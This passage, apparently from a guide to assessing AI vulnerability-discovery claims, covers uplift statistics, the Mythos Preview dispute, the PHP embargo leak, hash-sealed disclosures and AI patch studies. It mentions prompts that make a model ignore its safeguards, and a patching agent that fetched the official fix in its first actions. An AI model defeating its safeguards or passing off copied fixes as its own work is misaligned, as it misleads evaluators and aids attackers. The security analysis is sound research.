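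The rates are 18/20 = 0.9 and 9/20 = 0.45 vulnerabilities per project, so the rate ratio is 2, but counts this small vary a lot by chance. The Poisson model is a standard way to estimate how much. It assumes that vulnerabilities turn up independently of one another at a steady average rate, in which case the variance of a count is about equal to the count.

Ratios are lopsided, since halving and doubling are equally large changes but 0.5 and 2 are not equally far from 1. Statisticians therefore work with the logarithm of the ratio, where the two are symmetrical:

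1. The logarithm of the ratio is ln 2 = 0.693.
2. Its standard error is √(1/18 + 1/9) = √0.167 = 0.408. The smaller count contributes more of the uncertainty.
3. The 95% margin is 1.96 × 0.408 = 0.80.
4. Turning this back into a ratio gives e^0.80 = 2.23, so the interval runs from 2/2.23 to 2 × 2.23, or about 0.9 to 4.5.

The data are consistent with anything from a slight loss to more than a fourfold gain, so the firm has not ruled out that the AI made no difference. A doubling is still the best single estimate, and the firm may reasonably keep using the AI.

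Even this interval is probably too narrow, because vulnerabilities cluster. A programmer who forgets one length check tends to forget others, and an engineer who understands one mistake will look for similar ones. If the flaws in this trial always came in threes, the 18 and 9 vulnerabilities would amount to only 6 and 3 separate discoveries. The ratio would still be 2, but the standard error would be √(1/6 + 1/3) = 0.707, and the interval would widen to between 0.5 and 8.

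The penetration testing trial had this kind of clustering. In both groups, testers who broke into the internal network had findings on about eight machines, and testers who didn't had findings on fewer than two. One successful step made the rest possible, so the findings were far from independent. Yu and colleagues avoided the problem by comparing testers in pairs and counting only which of the two had found more.

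The firm could do something similar by counting the projects with at least one vulnerability, or by using a statistical method that estimates the clustering from the data. It could also run a larger trial. If the rates stayed the same, it would need about 54 projects for the bottom of the interval to reach 1 with independent flaws, or about 160 if the flaws came in threes. Few firms will pay for a trial that large to support a press release, which is a good reason to make a more modest claim.

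### A six-hour find and a three-model comparison

If the baseline is the same person before using AI, the uplift is very large for Otto, the CyberScoop reporter who found a flaw in a WordPress plugin. But much of the help came before the search. Google's Gemini pointed Otto to WordPress plugins, and then to plugins that manage files, because they have many users and a fair chance of flaws. It then supplied the text to search for in the code.

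The flaw was a cross-site request forgery, in which an attacker tricks a logged-in administrator's browser into making a change. Tutorials and scanners cover this well-known type of flaw, so a novice with a good tutorial and a free code scanner might have followed much the same route without the AI. The AI's advantage over those older aids could be much smaller than its advantage over no help at all. A fair trial would give one group of reporters chatbots and another group tutorials and a scanner, and would count everyone who gave up.

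Comparing models with one another has different pitfalls. Mitchell (2026), in *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws*, reported that the security company Echo had Claude Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3 search three open-source projects, using the same scaffold, code versions and checks. After Echo removed repeats and false alarms, 121 of 446 possible issues remained. Only one of these was found by all three models, 20 were found by two models, and each of the other 100 was found by only one.

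Echo concluded that different models find different flaws, so a defender may miss some that an attacker's model finds. This conclusion serves Echo's commercial interests. Its co-founder went on to tell readers that they also need to validate findings, test patches and deliver fixes across thousands of components, which is work that security companies sell.

Identical models could have produced these figures by chance. Suppose there were about 287 issues to find, and each model had a one-in-six chance of noticing any given one. On average, about 100 issues would be found by exactly one model, 20 by exactly two, and one or two by all three, which almost exactly matches Echo's result. Running the same model three times might have produced the same pattern. o3 found a known flaw in 8 of 100 runs, which shows how much luck can matter.

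The models probably differ to some extent, but to show it, Echo would have to run each model several times and check whether two runs of the same model agree more than runs of two different models. For anyone deciding whether to buy a second model, the right baseline is spending the same money on more runs of the first, and the repeated runs would supply that baseline too. Echo spent $303 on Mythos and $22 on GLM-5.3, so it could have repeated the GLM search more than 13 times for the price of the Mythos search.

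Only some of the 121 issues are confirmed vulnerabilities. Echo sent the 55 that the models had rated high or critical to automated testing, which confirmed 31 at high severity.

### The dispute over Claude Mythos Preview

The argument over Claude Mythos Preview in the spring of 2026 was largely about baselines. Anthropic reported that the model had found subtle flaws that had survived for decades, including a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and had written working exploits by itself. Skeptics replied that older or smaller models could have found the same flaws.

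*Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reviewed the public evidence and reached different conclusions for exploits and for discovery. It combined about fifteen security benchmarks, which mostly measure exploit building. Mythos Preview scored about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval from 3 to 13 months, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored about three months ahead. The baseline is the past rate of progress in models, so the result means that the ability came early, not that it would never have come. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* also found a step up over earlier models, especially in multi-step simulated attacks.

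Some of the disagreement came from comparing different versions of Mythos Preview under one name. Several early tests used a preliminary version that was close to GPT-5.5, but Anthropic gave its partners a much stronger one. Other tests were so easy for both Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 that they couldn't distinguish the two.

For discovery, Epoch AI's only baseline was the past rate. It tracked serious vulnerabilities from 21 large organizations, and the count was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. Anthropic had meanwhile offered up to $100 million in free model use through Project Glasswing. If those organizations put 3.6 times as much effort into searching in May as in 2025, they may have found 3.6 times as many flaws without any improvement in the tools. Epoch AI concluded that the practical gain in discovery was unclear, and that the model's advantage was more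 in raising fewer false alarms and judging severity better.

The curl project is the closest example of using earlier tools as the baseline. Its maintainers had already used several AI scanners when Mythos Preview examined the code and found one minor vulnerability. Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, saw no evidence that it found more than the earlier tools had. Epoch AI took this as a sign that the earlier tools had already caught what Mythos Preview could find.

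That is probably right, but it doesn't mean the earlier tools are equally good. The last tool to run has the least left to find. If Mythos Preview had run first, it might have found most of those flaws and left the other scanners with nothing to find. Comparing the tools would require running each one on the same version of curl, from before any of them had led to fixes. The code also still had flaws by then, as Anthropic's five confirmed findings in November showed.

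### Pointing a model at the flawed code

Other skeptics tested smaller models directly. AISLE's *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* reports giving eight models the code around flaws that Anthropic had publicized. All eight detected the flaw in FreeBSD, another operating system. One used only 3.6 billion parameters at a time and cost $0.11 per million tokens.

A commenter on *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found* objected that AISLE had given the models a small piece of code containing the flaw instead of a whole codebase to search. The commenter also calculated that the models had reported flaws in 18 of 18 tests on flawed code, but also in 12 of 18 tests on safe code. If those rates held across a program with 1,000 functions, one of them flawed, a model would flag the flawed function and about 666 safe ones. Somebody would have to check them all, so the model's low price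 would no longer matter much.

Results got worse when models had to search more code. In *Needles and haystacks*, Semgrep, which makes code scanners, describes giving five models the whole file containing the OpenBSD flaw, eight times each. No answer was completely correct. Qwen 3.6-plus came closest, naming the right function all eight times but treating it as the main problem only once. The task was still easier than Anthropic's, because Semgrep told the models in the prompt that the file contained a vulnerability.

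Vidoc Security did better with stronger models, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. According to The Decoder, it ran them in an open coding agent. Both models reproduced the FreeBSD flaw and one in Botan, a cryptography library. Only Opus 4.6 reproduced the OpenBSD flaw, and both models only partly worked out the flaws in two other programs. Scanning a file cost less than $30.

Pointing a model at the flawed code fairly tests whether it can recognize the flaw. To test fairly whether it would have found the flaw, testers also need to give it every other piece of the code in the same way and count its false alarms. A scaffold can do that automatically. AISLE built one that works through an entire codebase, and *System Over Model* reports that small models then detected the same FreeBSD flaw in repeated tests.

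This answers much of the objection, though AISLE designed the scaffold knowing which flaw it hoped to find. The new FreeBSD bugs it found the same way, which maintainers confirmed, are better evidence because nobody knew about them beforehand. AISLE also sells such a system, so it benefits if customers believe that the system matters more than the model.

The claim that only Mythos could find these flaws was too strong. Cheaper models could recognize several of the publicized ones, and some could probably have found them with a good scaffold. But building a working attack takes much more than recognizing a flaw, and there is good evidence of a real jump in capability at that later stage. To settle the remaining questions, someone would have to test each model with the same scaffold and budget on the same unpatched code, containing flaws that neither the models nor the testers knew about.

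### What to report when no baseline is feasible

Most teams will never run a trial, and a trial would make little sense for a single discovery. They can still avoid implying a comparison they didn't make. A team that writes "we found the flaw in two days instead of two months" has measured the two days but guessed the two months. If nobody measured a baseline, the team should say so in the same paragraph as the result.

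Partial comparisons often take little work. A team can run an older model in its scaffold, or a fuzzer with the same computing budget, on the pre-fix version of the code. It can also describe which tools and auditors had already examined the target, and for how long. Finding a flaw that ten years of fuzzing had missed is better evidence of uplift than finding one in a plugin that nobody had tested.

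Estimates are worth including if readers can see where they came from. Estimators should work separately and see the code but not the answer, since a flaw looks easy to find once somebody has explained it. METR (2026) instead had a language model read 5,305 records of coding sessions by seven of its staff and estimate how long each task would have taken without AI. The estimated time savings ranged from a factor of about 1.5 to 13. This method is much cheaper than a trial, but it covers only the tasks that people chose to give to the AI, so it probably overstates the gain across all their work.

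The invented firm that found the flaw in Pixlark could write:

> Our agent found the flaw in a weekend, with nine hours of an engineer's time. We did not measure how long the work would take without AI. Three outside engineers, who saw the code but not the flaw, guessed between 20 and 180 hours. A fuzzer with the same computing budget found nothing.

The firm should avoid reducing this to a single multiple, because dividing the guesses by nine hours gives anything from about 2 to 20 times, and 20 would almost certainly be the figure in the headline.

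## Deciding what to withhold, and proving it exists

The firm that found the Pixlark flaw could publish its nine hours of engineering time and its three outside guesses without harming anyone. Publishing the records behind those figures is riskier, because the agent's transcript may show exactly how to attack a library that many phones still use and may contain the engineer's passwords. The firm has to decide what to hold back and for how long, and how to persuade readers that the withheld records exist.

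### What full disclosure can expose

The clearest reason to withhold details of a flaw is that it has not been patched. That reason weakens once the maintainers release a fix, because anyone can then compare the old and new code, so hiding the flaw's location protects nobody for long. But the fix still has to reach users. After the PHP release of October 2026, Cisco researchers estimated that roughly half of the vulnerable systems might never receive a patch (Greig, 2026, *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*). A firm can therefore reasonably explain a flaw on the day the fix is released and withhold the working exploit for months.

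A prompt or scaffold that found one flaw may find others in different software, even after the first is patched. How much secrecy helps depends on how hard the prompt or scaffold would be to recreate. Kues published the whole prompt behind wp2shell, but he had adapted it from one that was already public, so a competent attacker could probably have written something similar. A prompt that makes a model ignore its safeguards is more dangerous. It keeps working until the model's provider blocks it, and nobody can block it in copies of the model that people have downloaded.

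Some of the sensitive material has nothing to do with the flaw. An agent reads configuration files and version histories, so its transcript can include access keys and programmers' email addresses. If a client hired the firm, the transcript may also quote pages of the client's private code. Access keys and passwords are no longer sensitive once someone changes them, but personal data remains sensitive. The firm may also regard its scaffold as a trade secret, which is a legitimate reason to withhold it but protects the firm rather than the public.

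A company that withholds a record "for security reasons" should specify the reason. Readers can expect to see the record after the patch if it was withheld because of an unpatched flaw, but they may never see it if the reason is a trade secret.

### How the PHP embargo broke

By the PHP Foundation's account, the coordinated disclosure of the two critical PHP flaws went well until two days before the planned release. On October 20, at about 15:00 UTC, the two CVE identifiers began circulating online. The identifiers are only numbers, but a post on the forum Hacker News added details. *Critical PHP Vulnerabilities Leaked Ahead of Scheduled Security Patch* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the post gave the severity, affected versions and announcement date, and mentioned that an attacker could take over a server. The post didn't explain how the flaws worked, and it gave the severity as 10 out of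 10 instead of 9.2. The user later claimed not to have known about any restrictions, according to Tom's Hardware's *Devastated forum user who accidentally broke the PHP news embargo comes clean*.

Other people filled in some of the missing details. The security company watchTowr confirmed that the identifiers were awaiting disclosure, and the researcher Kevin Beaumont used PHP's public test builds to work out the likely version numbers of the fixed releases. Calif mistakenly published a video of its exploit working on several targets, and copies circulated after the firm deleted it. Greig reports that the Foundation believed the video sped up other people's attempts to build an exploit.

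Early on October 21, Chainguard, a company that supplies ready-made software packages, released the fix before PHP did. It had received the patch in advance so that its customers could update at the agreed time. Attackers could now study the fix before most users could install it. Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, argued that reports of exploits justified releasing the fix early. Barnes (2026), in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo*, replied that the reports did not hold up.

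Lorenc's argument has some support, because Amazon had recorded an exploitation attempt four days before the patches, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026). But it is unclear whether Chainguard knew about that attempt. Shipping early also protected its own customers but put everyone else at greater risk. Waiting would have done those customers little harm. Broadcom (2026), which sells a similar service, held its packages until PHP's release and published the first ones less than an hour later.

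PHP's developers brought the release forward by a day but could not publish immediately because they were still packaging the fix. Companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline, and InfoQ reports that operators spent the day working out whether they ran PHP. Mass attacks began shortly after the patches came out, according to Arghire.

The leak probably did more to cause disruption than to help attackers. The Foundation looked at several supposed exploits that circulated that evening and found none that worked, though it couldn't see private ones. The first known attack attempts came three days before the forum post, so the post can't have caused them. But even a vague leak is more useful to attackers now than it used to be. Kues began his WordPress prompt by telling the model that a takeover flaw existed, and the forum post let anyone truthfully tell a model the same thing about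 PHP. Krazit wrote that the companies had kept the flaws quiet because current models can produce exploits for new flaws so quickly.

An uplift claim can reveal just as much. If Calif had announced in September that its AI could take over servers running a popular web language, attackers would have learned about as much as they did from the forum post. A claim about a single serious flaw should usually wait for the patch. Secrets that many people share are also hard to keep. If 200 people know about a flaw and each has a 0.5% chance of leaking it, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 63%.

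### Whether to treat AI-found flaws as already known

Some maintainers doubt that embargoes are still worthwhile. In April 2026, Jeremy Stanley wrote to oss-security, a public mailing list about flaws in open-source software. Stanley was tempted to assume that others could easily discover any flaw found with a language model, and to stop handling such flaws in secret. Clemens Lang, of Red Hat Enterprise Linux's cryptography team, added that several independent groups using language models had reported the same flaws during the embargo. *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (Bachmeyer, 2026) goes further, arguing that maintainers should treat flaws found with public models as already public, refuse to embargo them, and fix them in the open.

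Bachmeyer argued that secrecy can delay the fix and does little good if an attacker can run the same model. Someone honest who finds the same flaw will send a duplicate report, but a criminal won't tell anyone. Bachmeyer quotes a message in which Alan Coopersmith listed the Linux kernel and three DNS server projects as apparently agreeing.

A vendor posting as ROI AI took the opposing side in that exchange, arguing that private reports let maintainers work at their own pace, whereas public ones add time pressure and help attackers. It accepted that maintainers could fix the code in public if they left out sensitive details. It also doubted that duplicates were common, because it had reported about a dozen flaws to one major project and nobody had called any of them a duplicate. Bachmeyer answered that many maintainers no longer reply to bad AI reports, so the lack of complaints is weak evidence.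 Lang was also better placed to notice duplicates, since a reporter sees only its own reports. But the passage Bachmeyer quotes from Lang doesn't say how often rediscovery happens.

ROI AI had a product to sell, but its main argument is stronger than Bachmeyer allowed. A duplicate report shows that other people can find a flaw, while a public report tells every attacker about it. The disagreement depends on how likely attackers are to find the flaw independently. Suppose, as an invented example, that a fix takes eight weeks under embargo and two weeks in public. If there is a 5% chance each week that some attacker finds the flaw independently, an attacker will know about it for an average of 1.6 weeks under the embargo, which is slightly better than the full two weeks with public handling. If the weekly chance is 10%, the embargo average rises to 2.9 weeks and public handling is better. This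 comparison is somewhat unfair to the embargo, because one attacker with a secret will usually do less damage than thousands with a public report.

The PHP case supports both sides. Three teams using AI reached the out-of-memory problem within two weeks, but the first known attack attempt came 67 days after Calif's report, so the embargo may have protected users for most of that time. Bachmeyer's rule seems too strong for a critical flaw that is hard to fix. It is more persuasive for minor flaws, and curl now handles low- and medium-severity flaws in public.

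To apply any version of the rule, maintainers need to know how the finder found the flaw. If a public model finds a flaw from a one-line prompt, other people probably can too, but that is less likely if the work took an unreleased model and an expert's hints. The published accounts of the PHP case leave some doubt about which kind of model was used. Constantin reported that Calif used generally available models, while Krazit described the program behind the audit as giving projects access to restricted ones. Finders should include the model, the access tier and any hints in their first private report to the maintainers, even if these details are made public later.

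### A release schedule

The table proposes a schedule for a campaign that has found at least one serious, unpatched flaw.

| Record | Release | Reason or condition |
|---|---|---|
| Totals of targets, runs and candidate findings | At once | They give attackers almost no help |
| Total cost, hours worked and funding | At once | The same |
| Hashes of sealed documents | At once | They reveal nothing if the firm makes them properly |
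| Name of the software, affected versions, severity | After the patch | The PHP forum post contained little more |
| Explanation of the flaw | After the patch | Attackers can then study the fix anyway |
| Intervention log and redacted transcripts | After the patch | They may identify the flaw |
| Full transcripts | Vetted reader | Without passwords and personal data |
| Working exploit | Vetted reader | Public, if ever, once most users have updated |
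| Prompts that defeat a model's safeguards | Vetted reader, and the model's provider | A software patch doesn't make them harmless |
| Specialized scaffold | Vetted reader | It may be a trade secret or a general attack tool |
| Client code | Vetted reader | Only if the client agrees |
| Passwords, keys and personal data | Never | Change the passwords and keys first |

If a campaign covers only one program, even its totals may point to the flaw, so they should also be withheld until the patch is out. For larger campaigns, the early figures can be quite informative. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reported that the search that found the 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw took about a thousand runs and cost under $20,000. The successful run cost under $50, but they warned that this figure makes sense only in hindsight. Anthropic could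 safely have published those numbers before the patch without naming the software.

A company can also demonstrate an ability on old flaws while keeping new ones secret. More than 99% of the flaws that Carlini and colleagues had found were still unpatched, so they described two exploits that Mythos Preview had built for flaws fixed more than a year earlier. This is fairly safe, but it is weaker evidence, because the model may have read about those flaws in training. In a few tests on known Linux flaws, Mythos Preview referred to published walkthroughs.

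"After the patch" also needs a precise meaning. *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* (Garrity, 2026) reports that Anthropic's policy set a goal of sharing details after 90 days or after a patch, whichever came first, but elsewhere gave a usual wait of 45 days after the patch. Either rule is defensible, but readers can't tell which date to hold the company to. In June 2026, ten sealed findings had already passed 90 days. A schedule should give one latest disclosure date for each record, and the company should publish its reason for any extension.

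### Vetted readers in medicine and virology

Medical researchers face a similar problem with data on individual patients, because a combination of age, diagnosis and dates can identify someone even without a name. Unlike a software vulnerability, this risk cannot be patched. At an archive that admits only approved researchers, applicants describe their planned analysis, a panel reviews it, and they sign an agreement not to identify anyone. They may then have to work on the archive's secure system, from which they can take only their results.

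Access of this kind can expose exaggerated claims while keeping patient records private. In 2011, the device maker Medtronic agreed to give Yale University its trial data on Infuse, a product used to join bones in spinal surgery. Two independent teams analyzed the data and reported in 2013 that the product had little or no advantage over a bone graft. One team also concluded that early journal articles had misrepresented the product's benefits and harms. The process took about two years and depended on Medtronic's money and cooperation.

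Virologists had less success when they tried to restrict access at short notice. By 2011, Ron Fouchier's team in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in the United States had each created a form of the H5N1 bird flu virus that could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. That December, a US government advisory board asked *Science* and *Nature* to publish the conclusions without the details that would let others repeat the work. Many flu researchers objected that health agencies needed those details to recognize dangerous changes in wild viruses.

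The board wanted governments to share the details with people who needed them, but nobody had a workable way to decide who qualified or to stop recipients from passing the details on. In March 2012 it reviewed the revised papers and supported publishing both in full, unanimously for Kawaoka's and by 12 to 6 for Fouchier's. Both were published by the end of June.

Software flaws are easier to handle because the details can be published once a patch is out. A general attack scaffold is closer to the H5N1 papers, since no single fix makes it harmless. The dispute over those papers also suggests that a firm should choose its vetted readers before it has anything to withhold, because Fouchier had already described his work at a conference by the time the biosecurity board stepped in.

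### Sealing a document with a hash

While a record is secret, a hash commitment can show that it exists, just as it can for a campaign plan. A hash function computes the fingerprint, or hash, from the document, and there is no known practical way to work backwards from the hash to the document. The Pixlark firm could use one like this:

1. It assembles the report, the test image, the transcripts and the intervention log in one file.
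2. It adds a long random value to the file.
3. It runs the file through a hash function such as SHA-3.
4. It publishes the resulting hash somewhere that an outsider dates and archives, such as a public mailing list.
5. After the patch, it publishes the file, including the random value. Anyone can repeat step 3 and compare the two hashes.

The random value prevents an attacker from guessing the sealed text. Suppose the firm had sealed only the sentence "Pixlark has a memory error in color.c". An attacker could write the same sentence for 10,000 programs, 1,000 files in each and 20 kinds of flaw, then hash all 200 million versions and look for a match. An ordinary computer could do this in minutes. With a random value of 256 bits, the attacker would have to try each sentence with about 10⁷⁷ possible values, which is too many for any computer.

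If the firm has to redact the transcript later, it can hash each message with its own random value and seal the list of hashes. On release day it publishes the messages it can share and only the hashes of the rest. Readers can then check that nobody has changed, removed or reordered any messages since the firm sealed the list. A vetted reader still has to check what the hidden messages contain.

Redacting the name of the software is not enough, because a file path or an error message may still identify it. Before release, the firm could ask a colleague who didn't work on the project to try to identify the target from the redacted copy. It should also use the same label for the same secret throughout, so that readers can see, for example, that the agent reused a password it had found earlier.

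### What Anthropic's hashes prove

In April 2026, Carlini and colleagues published more than a dozen hashes of documents about undisclosed flaws and exploits that Mythos Preview had produced. They promised to publish each document within 135 days of reporting the flaw to the affected party. The period starts with the report, so flaws that Anthropic had not yet reported had no fixed deadline. The public ledger that followed in May uses the same method.

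Neither the April post nor Anthropic's description of what each ledger entry seals mentions a random value. The risk is probably small, because an attacker would have to guess long descriptions, reproduction steps and creation times exactly. But adding one takes almost no effort and would protect any short or incomplete entries.

A hash proves that a document existed by the time an outsider saw the hash, but it doesn't reveal what the document contains. Carlini and colleagues acknowledged in a footnote that the files "could be empty", but in their appendix they presented the hashes as commitments to the fact that Anthropic had these vulnerabilities. Readers can confirm that claim only after Anthropic publishes the documents and somebody reproduces the flaws on software from that time.

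Even an accurate document may not show whether a model or a person found the flaw. The ledger entries seal details such as the project and the flaw's location, description and severity ratings, but Anthropic lists no field for the prompt, the model version or human help. The hash would still match if an engineer had found a flaw by hand. Sealing the transcripts and the intervention log would better support a claim about the model's contribution, though a team could still edit them before sealing them.

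The dates also need checking. Anthropic explains on its dashboard that the "date committed" comes from its own records and can be earlier than the date the hash was computed. In September, Garrity found that Anthropic had updated the ledger only twice, in bulk, so the listed reveal dates didn't match when the findings appeared. A copy saved by an outsider is better evidence of when a hash was public.

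Selective reveals are as much of a risk for findings as for campaign plans. Anthropic's ledger makes them easier to notice, because the company never removes a hash and marks the entries it withdraws. Garrity counted 247 withdrawn or duplicate entries in September and only 202 fixed ones, and cited this to question Anthropic's high rate of confirmed findings. The count is weak evidence against that rate, because Anthropic also withdraws an entry when an edit to its details produces a new hash. But for entries withdrawn before the reveal, readers see only the hash and the commitment date, so they can't tell corrections from false alarms. A one-word reason for each withdrawal would let them do so without exposing the flaw.

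### Zero-knowledge proofs

With a hash, readers have to wait for the document. A zero-knowledge proof could convince them at once, because it lets someone show that a statement is true without revealing why. In the Pixlark case, the statement might be "I know a file that makes this version of Pixlark write outside its own memory." The firm and its readers would first agree on the exact program and a precise rule for what counts as a violation. Software would translate the program's execution into a huge set of equations. The firm would use its secret file to produce a proof that all the equations hold, and anyone could check the proof without seeing the file.

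In 2023, researchers presented Cheesecloth, a system that produced such proofs for two real flaws that were already public, Heartbleed in the encryption library OpenSSL and a memory flaw in the video software FFmpeg. The method takes a lot of computation because every step the program takes adds more equations, so an attack on a whole browser is far harder to prove than a crash in a small library. It also requires a violation that people can define exactly. Writing outside a program's memory qualifies, but whether a customer should be able to see a certain order depends on what the shop intended.

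Even if proofs were easier to produce, readers would normally have to know which program a proof is about, so a proof concerning PHP in September 2026 would have given attackers much the same hint as the forum post. It would also have supported only the existence claim. In principle, a company could prove that a certain model produced a certain output, but for a large language model this takes vastly more computation than running the model. Such a proof also wouldn't show who thought of the ideas in the prompt.

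### Review by a trusted outsider

For contribution and uplift claims, letting an outsider read the full records and publish a verdict is more practical. The outside firms that check Claude's findings already do part of this job, since they see details the public can't. But their published role doesn't include assessing how much of the work Claude did.

Suitable reviewers are scarce. They need to understand both the attack and the transcripts, and many qualified people work for competitors or customers of the company making the claim. Each reviewer is also one more person who could leak the flaw. Readers can't check the verdict themselves, so they have to trust a reviewer whom the company probably chose and paid.

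A firm can reduce these problems by appointing the reviewer before it knows the results and agreeing in writing to let the reviewer publish an unfavorable verdict. The verdict should list what the reviewer saw and what the firm held back. A statement such as "I read all 41 transcripts and the intervention log" is much stronger evidence than "an independent expert reviewed our findings".

### Weighing exaggeration against attacks

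Secrecy makes exaggeration harder to detect. Carlini and colleagues recognized that withholding details made some of their claims about Mythos Preview hard to verify. An overstated claim could have misled customers and governments, but if Anthropic had published everything, it would have given attackers exploits for unpatched flaws in every major web browser.

The attacks would have been worse than an inflated claim and harder to undo, because a company can't take back an exploit the way it can correct a claim. When in doubt, a company should keep the technical details private. That argument doesn't cover facts that are of little help to attackers, such as the number of runs, the funding or, after the patch, the help that people gave the AI. A company that cites the risk of attacks as its reason for withholding these facts is probably protecting itself.

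Readers should treat a claim that depends on a sealed record as unproven until the company publishes that record. They can give more credit to a company that has published earlier records on time, and less to one that has missed publication dates without explanation.

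## Checking a claim from outside

After a company publishes its sealed records or shows them to a vetted reader, someone still has to check the claim. This can take anywhere from an hour to several months, and the quickest check confirms only that the flaw exists. A reviewer can start with that check and stop once the claim fails or has enough support for the decision at hand. The table's estimates of effort are rough.

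| Check | Typical cost | What it can confirm |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduce the flaw | Minutes to days | The existence claim |
| Read the records | Hours to days | The contribution claim, if the records are complete |
| Reanalyze the data | Days to weeks | The reported totals and rates |
| Rerun the system | Model fees and days of work | That the AI can do its stated part again, and how often |
| Repeat the comparison | Weeks to months, often with new participants | The uplift claim |

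### Reproducing the flaw

In the fall of 2026, the maintainer of radare2, a tool for analyzing compiled programs, received 372 reports in one email from Anthropic's scanning service. Each included a crash log and a way to trigger the problem. *Myths in R2Land* (pancake, 2026), the maintainer's account, says he tested them all and found no false positives. One person running a hobby project could do this because the reports were easy to test.

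The tests did not settle the contribution claim, because a crash looks the same whatever contributed most to finding it. pancake gave much of the credit to Anthropic's private scaffold, which built and ran the program and verified the findings, and thought a prompt written with another company's model had also helped.

Some flaws never cause a crash. A logic bug breaks an unwritten rule about how the software should behave, for example by letting one customer read another's invoices. Such bugs rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect, according to Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026). The reviewer and the maintainers have to agree on the rule before anyone can test whether the software breaks it.

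Even a real crash can have the wrong cause. The test machine may have run out of memory, or someone may have built the program badly, so that it crashes on every file. Syed and Khan (2026), in *PHP2Shell and the Future of AI-Discovered Vulnerability Disclosure*, propose a differential test to rule out such causes. It is part of FedTrust-CVDv2, their framework of rules for deciding when people may act on a reported vulnerability. For each independent checker *j*, the test is:

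D_j = V_j ∧ ¬N_j ∧ ¬F_j

V_j is true if the signal, such as a crash, appears on the vulnerable build, N_j if it appears with a matched harmless control, and F_j if it appears on the fixed build. The symbols ∧ and ¬ mean "and" and "not", so D_j is true only if V_j is true and both N_j and F_j are false.

For the invented Pixlark flaw, a checker would first open the firm's test image in the old version of the library and confirm that the library crashes. The checker would then open an ordinary image of the same size and format in the same version. If the library crashed again, the test image would not be the cause. Finally, the checker would open the test image in the patched version. If the crash persisted, either the patch had failed or the crash had some other cause.

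A pass means that the patch stops this particular image. The patch might simply reject every image with that header, leaving the faulty code in place for another attacker to exploit. The test is therefore good evidence that the flaw exists, but much weaker evidence that a person or an AI has fixed it.

The result also applies only to the setup that the checker used. Syed and Khan point out that behavior under mod_php doesn't establish the same behavior under PHP-FPM, a different way of running PHP on a server. They also require checkers from separate organizations, so a company can't supply two confirmations by running two agents. If no fixed build exists, their rules still allow a private report to the vendor but can require more evidence before a public advisory.

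Syed and Khan tested their software on 675 constructed cases. It accepted all 25 valid cases and rejected all 650 invalid ones. The cases came from 27 scenarios, each copied 25 times with different identities, so the test covered only one kind of acceptable request and 26 kinds of violation, such as an expired approval or a changed list of recipients.

They also removed six safeguards one at a time. The software let through 75 invalid cases (three scenarios' worth) without the differential controls, and 50 without the rule on separate organizations. This is good evidence that the code enforces the rules they wrote. Syed and Khan don't claim an accuracy rate for real reports, and these tests can't provide one because the cases contained no real vulnerabilities and no model took part.

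### Reading the records and reanalyzing the data

A reviewer with transcripts can catch problems that no test of the finished product would reveal. *AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a Northwestern University study in which AI agents repaired known flaws. One agent with web access fetched the maintainers' own fix within its first four actions. Its patch would have passed any test, but it was weak evidence that the agent could repair a flaw nobody had fixed before.

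Reanalysis requires the underlying data but usually not access to the model. After OpenAI and the investment firm Paradigm released EVMBench, a test of AI on the security of blockchain programs, OpenZeppelin (2026) reviewed its contents. The company warned that public data on security issues often includes disputed and invalid findings, which can make a benchmark score misleading. OpenZeppelin sells security audits, so it has a commercial reason to stress expert review, but anyone who doubts its review can examine the same data.

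### The FLAWED dispute

The fullest recent example of reanalysis concerns a study of AI patches. On August 6, 2026, the password manager company 1Password published *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, a paper by Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet of its new research team. The acronym refers to patches that look like fixes but contain defects. The three researchers asked two models, ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, to repair six serious flaws. They chose flaws whose official fixes were complex and so recent that the models had probably not seen them in training.

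For 1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026), the team produced 540 patches per flaw with each model, or 6,480 in all, using nine prompts and three working arrangements. It excluded 400 attempts in which the model had apparently looked for the official fix. Of the remaining 6,080 patches, 26.0% closed the flaw without side effects, 20.1% closed it but changed how the program behaved (for example, by rejecting valid input), and 53.9% left the flaw open, added a new one, or both.

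On September 15, the security firm Trail of Bits published a critical review, which Wheeler summarizes in *Finding and Fixing Vulnerabilities Using AI*, an OpenSSF guide. Trail of Bits found that some prompts had told the models to apply the wrong fix or had forbidden testing, and that the team had used the models' default reasoning settings instead of the highest. It also found that 2,634 of 3,067 patches (86%) blocked the supplied exploit.

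The 86% and the 26% can both be right, because they count different things.

| What counts as success | Share of patches | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| The supplied exploit no longer works | 86% of 3,067 | Trail of Bits |
| The flaw is closed and no new one appears | 46% of 6,080 | 1Password |
| The same, and the program otherwise behaves as before | 26% of 6,080 | 1Password |
| The fix is also robust | 17% | 1Password |

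The last figure comes from 1Password's research page. It is probably the 26% minus the fragile fixes, since the team judged more than a third of the patches that closed a flaw to be fragile. In Spring AI, for example, user input could reach a part of the program that runs it as code. Both models often tried to fix this by disabling certain characters in the input. That may stop the supplied exploit, but an attacker might still reach the dangerous part with other characters. The sound repair is to replace that part with a restricted version.

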